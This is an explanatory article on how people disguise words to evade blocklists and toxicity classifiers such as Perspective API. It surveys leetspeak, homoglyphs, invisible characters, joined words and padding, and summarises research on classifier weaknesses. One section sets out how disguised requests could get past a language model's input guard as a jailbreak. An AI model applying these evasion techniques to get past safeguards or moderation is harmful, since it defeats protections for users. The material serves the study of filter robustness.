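# How people disguise words to get past content filters, and what that history says about language-model safeguards

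## What does a content filter read, and how can it be wrong?

A content filter is an automatic system that blocks, hides, flags or downranks text based on its content. Chat rooms, comment sections, search engines, mail services and social networks use filters because they receive far more text than human moderators could read. People soon learned to disguise words, a practice also called obfuscation, by changing a word's appearance, sound or meaning so that the filter misses it but a human reader still understands it. Some disguises alter the spelling, as when leetspeak turns "idiot" into "1d10t". Others replace the word with a code word, as in algospeak, the vocabulary that social media users adopt to avoid real or supposed automatic moderation. More recently, people have tried related tricks on large language models, whose safeguards are meant to keep them from answering harmful requests.

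Whether a disguise works depends on what the filter reads, which varies widely between filters. The mild insult "you are an idiot" illustrates the differences.

### Lists and patterns

The simplest filter searches every message for words or patterns on a list of forbidden ones, called a blocklist. A computer stores a message as a row of numbers, one or more for each character, and the filter compares these with the numbers for the listed word, without considering what either means. Even "I" and "i" have different numbers, so a programmer has to tell the software to treat them alike.

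The chat platform Discord offers its communities a tool of this kind, AutoMod. Discord explains in its guide for moderators that AutoMod matches keywords exactly, including spaces, but ignores capitalization, so the keyword "Test Filter" catches "test filter" but not "testfilter". With "idiot" on the list, AutoMod would stop "You are an IDIOT" but not "you are idiots", because the extra letter makes a different word.

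Moderators can loosen the match with an asterisk. Discord's *Auto Moderation*, a reference page for developers, lists four settings: a keyword can match a whole word, the beginning of a word, the end of a word, or any stretch of text. The entry "idiot\*" catches "idiots" and "idiotic", but also the *Idiotikon*, the standard dictionary of Swiss German. The moderators' guide gives similar examples, such as the entry "\*cat\*", which flags "scathing" and "locate".

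A filter can also match patterns, usually with a regular expression, or regex, which compactly describes many strings at once. In the expression `[i1]d[i1][o0]t`, each pair of square brackets matches any one of the characters inside it, so the expression covers 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 spellings, including "idiot" and "1d10t". On its help page for the feature, Discord recommends regex against people who misspell words on purpose. Its example is a moderator who would otherwise have to think up fifty variations of "free Nitro" (Nitro is the platform's paid subscription). Discord also warns that a badly written expression can stop everyone in a community from sending acceptable messages. And a pattern covers only the spellings its writer foresaw. The expression above doesn't allow for a hyphen, so "You are an id-iot" gets past it.

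### Pieces, scores and thresholds

A toxicity classifier uses a trained model instead of a word list. Developers collect comments, ask people to rate how abusive they are, and train the model on the ratings. The model then gives any new text a score. Conversation AI, the research group behind the widely used classifier Perspective API, describes the score as a measure of how similar a text is to comments that people have called toxic. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it will probably drive somebody out of the conversation.

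In many classifiers, a component called the tokeniser first cuts the text into pieces drawn from a fixed vocabulary. It usually keeps common words whole and splits rarer ones into fragments. The model then looks up a list of numbers for each piece, called an embedding, which training has adjusted to reflect how that piece tends to occur. *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* (2022) gives an example in which the tokeniser keeps "boston" whole but splits the misspelling "bosfon" into "bo", "sf" and "on". The misspelled word no longer has an embedding of its own, a difficulty that *Cyberbullying Classifiers are Sensitive to Model-Agnostic Perturbations* (2022) notes for BERT, a language model on which developers have built many classifiers. Some tokenisers can lose the spelling too. One tested in *A Vocabulary-Free Multilingual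 Neural Tokenizer for End-to-End Task Learning* (2022) replaced any piece missing from its vocabulary with a single marker for "unknown".

Suppose "idiot" is a single piece in the model's vocabulary. Every rated comment containing the word helped the model associate that piece with abuse. The model would probably receive "idi0t" as several fragments, most of which appeared in harmless text during training, and would have to detect the insult from their combination.

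The undisguised sentence "You are an idiot" may score 0.8 on Perspective's scale from 0 to 1, according to documentation quoted by a user on the code-sharing site GitHub. It is doubtful that this means eight in ten readers would find the comment toxic, as the quoted documentation has it. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study the service, which closes at the end of 2026, and argues that the score corresponds neither to the severity of a comment nor to the share of raters who agree about it. Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that runs Perspective, adjusted the scores against a collection of comments of which half were toxic, a proportion found in hardly any real discussion. It is safer to treat the score as the model's confidence under these artificial conditions, with 0.8 indicating more confidence than 0.6.

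A filter acts on a score only when it exceeds a threshold that someone has chosen. In the same GitHub thread, about a set of classifiers from the company Unitary, the user is told that 0.7 is a good starting point, but that the choice should depend on which mistakes the operator can tolerate. Coral, a comment system for news sites, set its default at 0.8 in older documentation. Discourse, a maker of forum software, lets administrators score every new post and automatically flag those that cross a threshold. So if "you are an idiot" scores 0.8, a site with a threshold of 0.7 flags it and a site with a threshold of 0.9 publishes it, even if both use the same classifier. Thresholds also vary in research, where Hartmann and colleagues found that they were chosen ad hoc and often not reported.

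### False positives and false negatives

A filter can wrongly flag an innocent text (a false positive) or miss a violating one (a false negative). Lowering the threshold for flagging reduces false negatives but increases false positives.

Lowering a filter's threshold to catch a few more insults can also flag many more innocent comments, as an invented example shows. Suppose 50 of 1,000 comments are insults. At a high threshold, the filter flags 60 comments, 40 of them insults, which leaves 20 false positives and 10 false negatives. At a lower threshold, it flags 120 comments, 48 of them insults, so it misses only 2 insults but wrongly flags 72 innocent comments. Precision, the share of flagged comments that are violations, falls from 67% to 40%. Recall, the share of violations that the filter catches, rises from 80% to 96%. At the lower threshold, the filter still treats about twelve in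 thirteen innocent comments correctly, but most of its flags are wrong because innocent comments far outnumber insults.

The standard example of a blocklist's false positive is the English town of Scunthorpe, whose name contains an obscenity in its second to fifth letters. Feather (1996), in *AOL censors British town's name!*, relays Doug Blackie's account of trying to sign up with the internet provider AOL. The registration program rejected his home town, but after discussions with AOL's staff he found that it would accept "Sconthorpe". Smith (2016), in *What Made Scunthorpe Famous*, quotes an AOL spokeswoman who told the local newspaper that the company had renamed the town to avoid causing offence and that its technicians were working to remove the block. Programmers now call it the Scunthorpe problem when a filter blocks an innocent word because it contains a forbidden string.

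The problem recurred for years. In 2004 Google's SafeSearch, an optional filter for search results, was hiding the Sussex Archaeological Society because "Sussex" ends in "sex". Smith quotes the Google engineer Matt Cutts, who defended the filter as a trade-off between precision, recall and safety, and said that people who switch SafeSearch on mostly accept some overcaution. That is a fair defence of a filter that users choose, but it would not have helped the band October Drift, which Facebook blocked from paying to promote a post about its concert in Scunthorpe. According to The Independent's *Facebook bans users from promoting posts with the word ‘Scunthorpe’ in them*, Facebook appeared to allow such posts on appeal, but appeals over last-minute posts tended to finish after the concert.

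Filters block names like Scunthorpe and Sussex when they search for forbidden strings inside longer words. *Taboo toponymy*, a post on the linguists' blog Language Log, calls this substring search much more dangerous than searching for whole words. Whole-word matching would have spared both names, but it also passes "youidiot", which any reader can divide correctly. Discord's guide instead recommends an allowlist, a list of words the filter should ignore, so that a block on "cat" does not also block "catch". Someone then has to think of the innocent words in advance as well as the forbidden ones.

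Classifiers have a similar problem, which is harder to spot because nobody wrote down the rule that causes it. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google rates People of Color and gays* reports that Perspective gave "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" a 32% probability of being toxic, and the same sentence with "French man" 3%. Neither would be a false positive at a threshold of 0.7, but the difference shows that words for a group of people can raise a harmless sentence's score and leave it closer to being blocked. Classifiers can also miss abuse in one language that they catch in another. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. Thresholds in ordinary use would miss the Hindi word, and one low enough to catch it would also flag a lot of harmless text.

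Some errors come from missing context rather than from spelling or language. A blocklist or a context-free classifier treats "you are an idiot" the same way whether a stranger writes it in anger, a friend writes it in affection, or the target copies it into a complaint to the moderators. Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit that Hartmann and colleagues say its published documentation leaves out.

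### The sender, the intended reader and the filter

Blackie's "Sconthorpe" was an accidental disguise. The program accepted it, and anyone who knew the map of England would have known which town he meant. Readers also understood the misspellings that got past Twitter's filter in May 2020. Language Log's *The Scunthorpe effect rides again* quotes a Guardian report that the network's anti-pornography filter kept the name of Dominic Cummings, then the British prime minister's chief adviser, off the list of trending topics, while misspellings such as "#dominiccummigs" appeared there.

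Someone disguising a message needs a text whose meaning the intended reader can recover and the filter cannot. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (2022) describes deliberate misspelling as a common technique that human readers understand and machine-learning models do not. A person who sees "1d10t" can recognise "idiot" from the shapes of the digits, the sound of the word, the rest of the sentence and a memory of having seen the trick before. A blocklist filter can only compare the characters with its list. A classifier splits the text into tokens and interprets them using what it learned in training. That is more than a list contains, and it may cover some disguises, but not necessarily this one.

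A disguise therefore fails if it is so light that the filter still matches the word, or so heavy that the reader can't recognize it either. Senders also don't have to invent the disguise themselves. Smith quotes the video maker Tom Scott, who says that in a school, if one pupil knows how to get round the filter, all their friends will too.

### When the intended reader is a language model

A company that offers a large language model to the public can protect it in several places. Safety training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. A guard model, which is a separate classifier, can check what the user types before the language model answers, and can also check the answer before the user receives it. Some of these filters have thresholds, as filters for comment sections do. In Google's *Safety settings* for an earlier generation of its models, developers chose whether to block only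 text with a high probability of being unsafe or also text with a medium or low probability. Newer guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma take a written policy along with the text, as Hartmann and colleagues note, so whoever writes the policy decides what counts as a violation.

The three parties are still present, but here the model is the intended reader. A disguised request works only if the input guard misses its meaning and the model recovers it. The model must then answer despite its safety training, which makes it part of the filter as well as the reader. An input that gets a model to give an answer its safeguards should prevent is a jailbreak. Disguising the request may not be enough for a jailbreak, because the output guard reads the answer. If the answer is in plain words, that guard may catch what the input guard missed.

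## In what ways can a word be disguised?

Someone who wants to get "idiot" past a filter can change its characters, respell it so that it still sounds the same, or say the same thing in other words. These methods often overlap, but each relies on the reader knowing different things, and each is hard for different filters to catch.

### Changing the characters

A person can read a leetspeak spelling such as "1d10t" just by knowing what the letters look like. The spelling gets past a blocklist entry that matches only the exact word, and it may also confuse a classifier.

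A homoglyph is a character that looks like another, so the reader doesn't have to decode anything. The Latin "o" and the Cyrillic "о" look identical in most typefaces, but a computer stores the Latin letter as 111 and the Cyrillic one as 1086. A program that compares these numbers therefore treats "idiоt" with the Cyrillic letter as a different word. Invisible characters have the same effect. Unicode, the standard that assigns the numbers, includes a zero-width space, which marks a possible line break but displays nothing. If a writer puts one in the middle of "idiot", the reader sees an intact word but an exact match fails. These tricks can affect both blocklists and classifiers unless other software cleans up the text first. Such cleaning is why accented letters, as in "ïdiot", often fail. *Perturbations in the Wild* (Le, Lee and colleagues, 2022) points out that the common lower-case version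 of the language model BERT strips accents by default.

Writers can also keep every letter and change the spacing. A filter that looks for whole words misses "youidiot", and it may treat "i d i o t" as five one-letter words. Readers can understand both without special knowledge, and fluent readers can also understand words with scrambled letters. Virus Bulletin's *Spell Breaker* (2005), an entry in a catalogue of spammers' tricks, recorded an advertisement for a diet patch with words such as "Amizang", "pacth" and "ponuds". The sender had kept the first and last letters of each word and shuffled those in between, which would turn "idiot" into "idoit".

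### Keeping only the sound

"Idjit" looks less like "idiot" than "1d10t" does, but it sounds similar enough to be understood. The reader has to pronounce it, at least silently, and know spoken English well, so someone who learned the language mainly from books might miss it. An exact blocklist also misses it, and software that turns digits back into letters doesn't help, because "idjit" contains no digits. A milder example from social media is "blink in lio", which swaps the opening sounds of "link in bio".

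Chinese gives writers more sound-alike substitutes because many characters share a pronunciation. The word 笨蛋 (*bèndàn*), a mild term for a fool, ends with the character for "egg". A writer can replace that character with 但 ("but"), which is pronounced the same. The writer can also type "bendan" in Pinyin, the standard spelling of Mandarin in Latin letters, or just the initials "bd". A filter that searches for the original two characters misses all these versions. Readers need to know Mandarin pronunciation to understand them, and they also need a fair amount of context for the initials.

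Some substitutes also make sense as ordinary words. Chinese users have referred to the Communist Party leader Xi Jinping as 细颈瓶, "narrow-necked bottle", which sounds like his name. A censor who adds the phrase to a blocklist also blocks people talking about bottles.

Chinese writers can also split a character into its components, writing 好 ("good") as 女子. According to *Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026), a 2014 study of Chinese nicknames for people and other entities found such splitting alongside substitution by sound, translation and historical allusion.

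### Changing the meaning

Some social media users write "music festival" when they mean a protest. Both words are ordinary and correctly spelled, so software that corrects spelling does not change them. A blocklist that catches the phrase also blocks posts about real music festivals. A classifier will probably score the phrase as harmless unless the rest of the post reveals its meaning. Readers cannot work out a code word from its letters either, so they must know the convention or guess the meaning from context.

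Euphemisms are easier for outsiders to understand. Most English speakers will understand that "not the brightest bulb in the box" means an idiot, even if they have never heard the phrase before. Spammers used euphemisms too. In *How Many Ways Can You Spell V1@gra?* (American Scientist, 2007), the columnist Brian Hayes lists "the little blue pill" and "impotence meds" among the ways to advertise Viagra without naming it. He adds that a filter trained on new messages soon learns such phrases, but by then the spammer can move on to others.

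An emoji can be a simple picture or a code word. In *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) replaced the word "brain" with a picture of one in some of their test sentences, which needs little explanation. Using a clown face to mean "idiot" depends on a convention, though a widespread one. Emoji have their own character codes, so a moderator can put them on a blocklist, but blocking the clown face could also block posts about circuses.

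A changed spelling can make a word easier to notice. Hayes relays an argument by Paul Graham, a programmer who helped make trainable spam filters popular, that few honest correspondents put a 1 or an @ in the middle of a word, so a filter can learn to treat the disguise as evidence of spam. Code words and euphemisms don't provide this evidence. However, readers who haven't learned a code word won't understand it. In a dog whistle this is intentional, because the sender also wants to hide the meaning from part of the human audience.

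Users combine these methods. "Le dollar bean", a spoken disguise for "lesbian", comes from the written disguise "le$bian". Firoozfar and colleagues describe a TikTok creator who spelled out a blocked search term in three emoji, each of which the viewer has to decode in a different way.

### How researchers sort the disguises

Published classifications differ mainly in how finely they divide the techniques. Fillies and Paschke, in a 2024 study, sorted 69 algospeak terms from earlier literature into seven strategies. Firoozfar and colleagues propose eleven classes with 33 subdivisions, based on how a writer hides the meaning and how a reader recovers it, and deliberately ignore the topic and the writer's motive. Both schemes let a term belong to more than one category. Most of the categories fall under characters, sound or meaning, as this rough comparison shows.

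| What changes | Fillies and Paschke | Firoozfar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | Misspellings that give an unknown word; misspellings that give a known word; abbreviations | Altered spelling; compressed forms such as abbreviations; reversible codes |
| Sound | Phonetic substitution | Phonetic substitution |
| Meaning | Repurposed words; paraphrase; pictures | Code words; nicknames for particular people or companies; circumlocution; metaphor and metonymy; pictures and symbols |
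| Varies | No separate strategy | New words made from recognisable parts, such as "unalive"; translation or a change of script |

The seven strategies separate misspellings that happen to form another real word from those that don't, a division the eleven classes don't make at the top level. The difference matters to anyone who runs a blocklist, because a real word also has innocent uses. But the eleven classes do cover reversible codes such as ROT13, which moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet and turns "idiot" into "vqvbg". Hardly anyone can read that at sight, so it works poorly as an insult in a comment section. A third classification, by the linguists Calhoun and Fawcett, covers TikTok videos, so it also includes intonation and gesture, which a text filter never receives.

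Firoozfar and colleagues tested whether these differences matter in practice. Two trained annotators labelled 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky for coded language, and the researchers then gave three large language models the same task. Each model did the task once without a classification and once with each of five classifications in its instructions. GPT-5.4 labelled 78.5% of the posts correctly without a classification, 79.4% with the seven strategies and 84.3% with the new eleven-class scheme. It did slightly worse with Calhoun and Fawcett's classification and with the Chinese one from 2014 than with none. The researchers attribute this to partial coverage, and a model could plausibly overlook whatever its list leaves out.

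The benefit was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose score rose from 82.2% to 83.2%. The researchers also tested their own scheme on the kind of posts they had used to develop it, although it came first on a separate set of Chinese reviews too. The improvement in finding the exact coded words came mostly from flagging more of them, and precision fell somewhat. People don't find the sorting easy either. Two annotators scored 0.85 on whether a post contained coded language and 0.79 on which class it belonged to, using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

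### Group badges and ways round a filter

Leetspeak developed in the 1980s on bulletin board systems, computers that people dialled into by telephone to exchange messages and files. Its name comes from "elite", a status that gave favoured users access to extra folders, games and chat rooms. One theory is that users invented the spelling to get round operators' filters on discussion of hacking. The Conversation's *What is algospeak?* similarly credits users of these boards with workarounds to evade moderation, some of which people still use on TikTok.

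The evidence for that origin is thin, and much of leetspeak makes better sense as a way to show membership in a group. A respelling such as "hax0r" for "hacker" might get past a filter, but evasion doesn't require playful endings and grammatical jokes. Writers also used the harder forms to keep newcomers out. The Conversation compares this kind of language with Cockney rhyming slang, which emerged in nineteenth-century London, long before automatic filters existed. Both motives were probably present early on, but nobody can now measure how much each contributed.

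The motive is clearer in AOL's chat rooms. Boing Boing's *Google's troll-fighting AI can be defeated by typos* describes how AOL used regular expressions to block swearing and how users got past them by writing "ph" for "f" or "1" for "i". The account is brief and was written years later, so it is better evidence that the trick existed than of how often it worked.

Spammers wanted to get their advertisements delivered, not to belong to a community. *Spammers, Human Mind Do Battle Over Spelling* (Hanrahan, 2004), a Wall Street Journal article, reported that by February 2004 the anti-spam company Commtouch was warning that spammers exploited a quirk in how people read to get nonsense words past filters. A post on an academic mailing list, *17.535 spam and subject fields*, compared spammers' look-alike symbols with the mistakes of text-scanning software, which confuses characters of similar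 shape because it doesn't know what the words mean. Spammers used that weakness to their advantage. The post treated spellings that play on sound as a separate device.

Chinese substitutes for blocked names and topics likewise began as a way to evade keyword censorship. Most algospeak also began as evasion. *Among the New Words* explains that the term joins "algorithm" and "speak". Fillies and colleagues argue that its users want to be understood by a broad audience and to exclude only the machine, which is nearly the opposite of a secret language. Such words can still become a sign of belonging once a community adopts them. A moderator who sees "1d10t" can't tell from the spelling alone whether the writer was evading a filter or just showing off.

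### How many spellings are possible?

Suppose a writer can use three forms of "i" ("i", "1" and "!"), two of "d" ("d" and "cl"), three of "o" ("o", "0" and "ø") and two of "t" ("t" and "7"). "Idiot" then has 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 108 spellings. Allowing an optional dot in each of the four gaps between letters multiplies this by 2⁴ = 16, for a total of 1,728.

An exact blocklist needs 1,728 entries to cover them. One regular expression does the same job:

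`[i1!]\.?(d|cl)\.?[i1!]\.?[o0ø]\.?[t7]`

Here `\.?` stands for the optional dot. A large count therefore doesn't prove that a filter is helpless, although this expression still misses "idiiot".

On a humorous web page, Rob Cockerham of Sacramento gave a far larger figure of 600,426,974,379,824,381,952 ways to spell "Viagra". Language Log's *Opacity of the week* lists an earlier post with that number in its title, dated 16 April 2004, so the count is at least that old. According to American Scientist, Cockerham found 3 forms of V, 12 of I, 17 of A, 2 of G and 3 of R. Because A appears twice, this gives 3 × 12 × 17 × 2 × 3 × 17 = 62,424 spellings. He then allowed any of 192 printable characters in each of the seven positions before, between and after the letters, which multiplied the total by 192⁷.

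Nearly all of the enormous number comes from those insertions. If "idiot" could have any of 192 characters, or none, in each of the four gaps between its letters, its 108 spellings would become about 150 billion. Hayes objects that most such strings are as unreadable to a person as to a machine. He would allow only spaces and punctuation as insertions, but would also count doubled letters, which Cockerham left out. On that basis, he considers it safe to say that "Viagra" has at least a million readable spellings, though this is a rough estimate.

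### Which spellings do people actually use?

Hayes also read about 10,000 of his own spam messages, found 113 spellings of the drug's name, and counted how often each occurred in the 88,324 spam messages he had received over three years. Some spellings, such as "VtAGGjRA", appeared only once and may have come from a program that generated random variants. Such a spelling can be hard for a filter to judge if it scores each word by how often it has occurred in spam, because a new word has no score. But spammers used little of the available variety and mostly repeated the same few spellings. "V1agra" turned up more than 400 times, and the undisguised name was the most common of all. Hayes found this puzzling, since his own filter sent nearly all the messages to the junk folder however they spelled the word. His counts come from one person's mailbox, so they don't show what other filters let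 through.

Le and colleagues looked for the same gap between possible and actual spellings in online comments. They built ANTHRO, a system that collects spellings people have already written, whereas researchers who test classifiers often write programs that misspell words by fixed rules. The team gathered more than 18 million sentences from nine datasets, chosen because they contained a lot of offensive text, and extracted over 600,000 spelling variants.

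To find them, ANTHRO first groups words by sound. It adapts Soundex, an old method for indexing surnames that keeps the first letter, drops the vowels and turns the remaining consonants into digits, so "Smith" and "Smyth" both become S530. The adapted version also recognises look-alikes, such as a zero for an "o". From each group, ANTHRO keeps only the words that a few single-character edits can turn into the target word, which excludes many words that just happen to share a sound code.

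The researchers compared ANTHRO with three rule-based programs. They generated variants of more than 3,000 offensive words and searched for them in 34 million comments on news sites. Of ANTHRO's variants, 55.7% appeared in the comments, compared with 7.1% of the roughly 152,000 variants from TextBugger, a program that imitates typing errors. The other two programs produced about 19,000 variants each. VIPER, which adds accents, had 25 matches, and DeepWordBug, which Le and colleagues describe as using homoglyphs, had 51.

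ANTHRO was bound to do well, because it copies people's misspellings and had drawn partly on news comments. The other programs' poor results are more informative, because they show that commenters rarely or never write most of the misspellings that researchers invent by rule. Moderators may have deleted some variants before anyone could collect them, but this can hardly explain such a large gap. Accented and look-alike letters are also awkward to type on an ordinary keyboard, though this matters less to someone who sends the same message a million times. Hayes received spellings such as "VÌagra" in large batches.

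In a second comparison, Le and colleagues took five common swear words and counted only variants that at least 50 different people had used on Reddit. TextBugger's share rose to 51.6% (126 of 244) and ANTHRO's to 82.4% (266 of 323). People misspell very common words in so many ways that a program has a better chance of producing a familiar misspelling.

Le and colleagues also showed people pairs of altered comments, one from ANTHRO and one from TextBugger, and asked which better kept the original meaning and which a human was more likely to have written. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, paid online workers favoured ANTHRO, with scores of 0.82 for meaning and 0.71 for human likeness. Professional annotators gave it 0.75 and 0.70. The examples help explain these preferences. ANTHRO's "gaarbage" still reads as "garbage", while TextBugger's "garage" is a different word, and a person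 seems more likely to type "mor0ns" than "ewited" for "edited".

ANTHRO selects spellings for their resemblance to a word and cannot detect the writer's purpose. Its collection includes spellings with hyphens or repeated letters, such as "diiirty", which might be meant to evade a filter or only to add emphasis. It also includes "democRATs", where the capitals add an insult.

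## Why did toxicity classifiers miss misspelled insults?

On 23 February 2017, Jigsaw opened a website where anyone could type a sentence and see Perspective's toxicity score for it. Four days later, according to the University of Washington, a team of its electrical engineers posted a paper showing that adding one letter or full stop could turn a high score into a low one.

### Nine sample comments

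In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) could only submit text and read the score, like any other visitor to the site, with no access to the model or its training data. They took nine insulting comments about climate change, Brexit and the US election from the site's samples. In each comment they changed the abusive words by doubling a letter, swapping two letters, adding a dot or spacing the letters out, trying different changes until the score dropped sharply. They also wrote a version of each comment that negated the insult, usually by adding "not".

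| Sample comment | Original score | Misspelled | Insult taken back |
|---|---|---|---|
| "If you think differently you're an idiot" (end of a longer comment) | 84% | 20% ("idiiot") | 73% |
| "They're stupid, it's getting warmer" (start of a longer comment) | 86% | 2% ("st.upid") | 74% |
| "It's stupid and wrong" | 89% | 17% ("stuipd") | 83% |
| A comment calling a candidate's voters morons | 80% | 13% ("mo.ron") | 65% |

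The other five comments followed the same pattern. The originals scored between 79% and 91%, the misspelled versions between 2% and 20%, and the versions without an insult between 65% and 84%. A site with a threshold of 70% would have flagged all nine originals and published all nine disguised insults. It would also have flagged seven of the nine versions without an insult, which said somebody was *not* stupid, or something similar.

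Hosseini and colleagues also found that a misspelling that worked in one sentence worked in others. A user could therefore rely on a list of working misspellings for common insults, and easily share it, instead of experimenting with every new comment.

The table shows that misspellings that fooled Perspective were easy to find, but not that every misspelling worked. The researchers report only their successes and don't say how many attempts each one took. They also describe Perspective as somewhat robust to insults with random misspellings. Nobody tested whether readers still understood the altered comments, although readers would almost certainly understand "idiiot".

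### What a changed letter does to the score

A toy classifier with invented numbers shows how one letter can make so much difference. It has a list of the words in its training data, each with a weight learned in training, which is high if the word occurred mostly in abusive comments and low if it occurred mostly in friendly ones. To score a comment, it starts at −2, because most comments are harmless, and adds the weight of every word. It then converts the total, *x*, into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula `1 / (1 + e^(−x))`.

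Suppose "idiot" has a weight of 3.5, "you" 0.5, "not" −0.5, and "are" and "an" 0. All words missing from the list share a single "unknown" entry, which also has a weight of 0.

| Comment | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|
| You are an idiot | −2 + 0.5 + 3.5 = 2 | 0.88 |
| You are an idiiot | −2 + 0.5 + 0 = −1.5 | 0.18 |
| You are not an idiot | −2 + 0.5 − 0.5 + 3.5 = 1.5 | 0.82 |

The classifier stores everything it learned about the insult under the spelling "idiot". When it looks up "idiiot", it finds no match and uses the entry for unknown words. It therefore doesn't add the 3.5 for "idiot", and the score depends on "you are an", which is just as likely to come before "angel". The classifier gets the negated comment wrong for a related reason. It adds the weight of "not", but nothing in the sum connects that word to the insult it cancels.

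Perspective used a more complicated model than this. Kahu and Ahuja (2025), in *All You Need is "Leet"*, describe the version they tested as a convolutional network, which looks for telling combinations of neighbouring words. With enough training examples, such a model could learn that "not" changes the meaning of what follows. But by their account it too began by looking up each word, in a table of about 300,000 embeddings, and a misspelling that isn't in the table has no embedding.

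This explanation is partly an inference, because Jigsaw never fully disclosed how Perspective worked. But Hosseini and colleagues observed that most of the misspelled and random words they typed in received the same score, 34%. That would be expected if the model treated them all as one unknown word, and unlikely if it had separate information about each. Dots may have worked differently, since many programs split text at punctuation and would turn "mo.ron" into "mo" and "ron".

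Classifiers whose tokenisers split unfamiliar words into fragments rarely need an entry for unknown words. Such a model can detect the insult in "idiiot" if its training data included enough similar misspellings in comments that people rated as abusive. Otherwise it has the same problem as the toy classifier.

A character-based model loses less information when a word is misspelled because it reads short runs of characters instead of whole words, and most of these runs survive a small change. "Idiot" contains four runs of two letters (id, di, io, ot) and three runs of three (idi, dio, iot). "Idiiot" keeps all of them except "dio". If the model has learned to associate these runs with abuse, the misspelled word keeps most of that association.

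### Joined words and added words

In *All You Need is "Love"* (2018), Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues rebuilt and tested seven hate-speech detectors from four earlier papers. Two of the detectors were character-based and five were word-based. Hate speech is a narrower category than toxicity, but these detectors, like toxicity classifiers, learned from texts that people had labelled.

The researchers wrote programs that changed the hateful texts in the test data in six ways. One swapped letters in the middle of words, and another rewrote words in leetspeak. A third split words with spaces, and a fourth removed all the spaces from a text. The last two added 10 to 50 harmless words to the end, taken either from a list of common English words or from the harmless part of the detector's training data.

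The table gives F1 scores for one detector of each kind. F1 combines precision and recall in one number, where 1 is perfect and 0 means the detector found none of the hateful texts.

| Change to the hateful texts | Character-based detector | Word-based detector |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Letters swapped | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Leetspeak | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| Words split | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Words joined | 0.54 | 0.00 |
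| Common words added | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Words from harmless training texts added | 0.47 | 0.15 |

Removing the spaces between words was the most damaging change for all five word-based detectors, whose scores fell to 0.01 or less. These detectors treat "youareanidiot" as a single word, which almost certainly did not appear in their training data. They treat all unknown words as the same word, so every joined text gets the same result regardless of its content. The character-based detectors lost only the character sequences that include a space, which mark where words begin and end.

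Whether a detector misses all the joined texts or flags them all depends on what it happened to associate with unknown words during training. One detector treated them as a sign of harmless text. This had made it look unusually good in an earlier test on tweets that were offensive but not hateful. It correctly labelled 89% of them as not hateful, while four other detectors managed between 23% and 40%. It did well because its vocabulary was small. Gröndahl and colleagues found that, on average, more than 40% of the words in each tweet were unknown to it.

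Added words exploit a different weakness, because the classifier still detects the insult. In the toy classifier, friendly words with a weight of −1 each would lower the total, and enough of them would outweigh "idiot". To a human reader, one insult can make a comment abusive, however many compliments surround it. Gröndahl and colleagues say that classifiers measure the *prevalence* of hateful material when they should detect its *presence*. Character-based models have this weakness too, and added words hurt them more than any other change. A blocklist doesn't have it, since a single match is enough. Spammers had already padded their messages with innocent words to get past trainable mail filters.

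Adding a swear word can also make a harmless sentence score as toxic. When Gröndahl and colleagues inserted a common one into "You are great", Perspective's score rose from 0.03 to 0.82. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) cites criticism of Perspective for relying on surface patterns such as swear words and for the false positives that result.

Gröndahl and colleagues then combined the two strongest methods by joining the words of each text and adding the word "love". *Hate speech detecting AIs are fools for "love"*, an announcement by the Finnish research institute HIIT, gives the example of "I hate you" becoming "Ihateyou love". The word-based detectors again scored 0.01 or less, and the character-based ones fell from 0.75 to 0.52 and 0.55. Perspective's scores for the nine comments from the 2017 study fell to between 0.15 and 0.37. At the time, Perspective labelled anything under 0.40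 "unlikely to be considered toxic".

The two kinds of detector are hard to compare directly because they worked on different kinds of text. Both character-based detectors used Wikipedia comments, which averaged 84 words, while all the word-based ones used tweets, which averaged about 20. Adding fifty words dilutes a tweet far more than it dilutes a long comment. Training data also affected the results within one kind of model. After common words were added, the same word-based design scored 0.64 when trained on one collection of tweets and 0.18 when trained on another. I still expect character-based models to cope better with altered spelling and spacing, because they read characters rather than whole words, but it is hard to tell from these figures how much better.

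The detectors could also fail when nobody had disguised the words. One character-based model scored 0.86 on Wikipedia comments, averaged over hateful and harmless texts, but 0.24 on tweets about refugees and Muslims. It had apparently learned the vocabulary of one kind of abuse, so people could get past it by using different insults, without misspelling them.

### Misspellings found by a program

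Hosseini and colleagues had searched by hand for misspellings that worked. In *White-to-Black*, Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019) automated the search and asked whether changes that fool one classifier also fool another. They trained their own toxicity classifier on 160,000 Wikipedia comments, so they had full access to it and could calculate which single-letter replacements would lower its score most. They then trained a second model to imitate these choices, which made the search much faster, and tested the resulting sentences on Perspective.

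The test used 136 toxic sentences. The program replaced letters until the researchers' own classifier scored a sentence below 0.5, which took five replacements on average. Perspective's average score for the sentences fell from 0.90 to 0.67, and 42% of them lost the label "toxic".

Gil and colleagues counted a sentence as toxic if it scored above 0.7, non-toxic if it scored below 0.3 and uncertain in between. The 42% includes sentences that only dropped to "uncertain". A site with a threshold of 0.7 would have published all of the 42%, but a stricter site would have caught some. The other 58% stayed above 0.7 even though every sentence had got past the first classifier, so the two classifiers shared only some of their weaknesses.

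Gil and colleagues also checked whether people still found the altered sentences toxic. Annotators labeled 87.6% of them toxic, compared with 89.8% of unaltered toxic sentences, so the changes seem to have preserved most of the meaning. However, these altered sentences came from a different version of the program than the ones sent to Perspective. Some of the published examples are much harder to read than "idiiot". In one, "This article sucks" became "This article xuxks", which lowered Perspective's score from 0.93 to 0.22.

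### The same misspellings in later years

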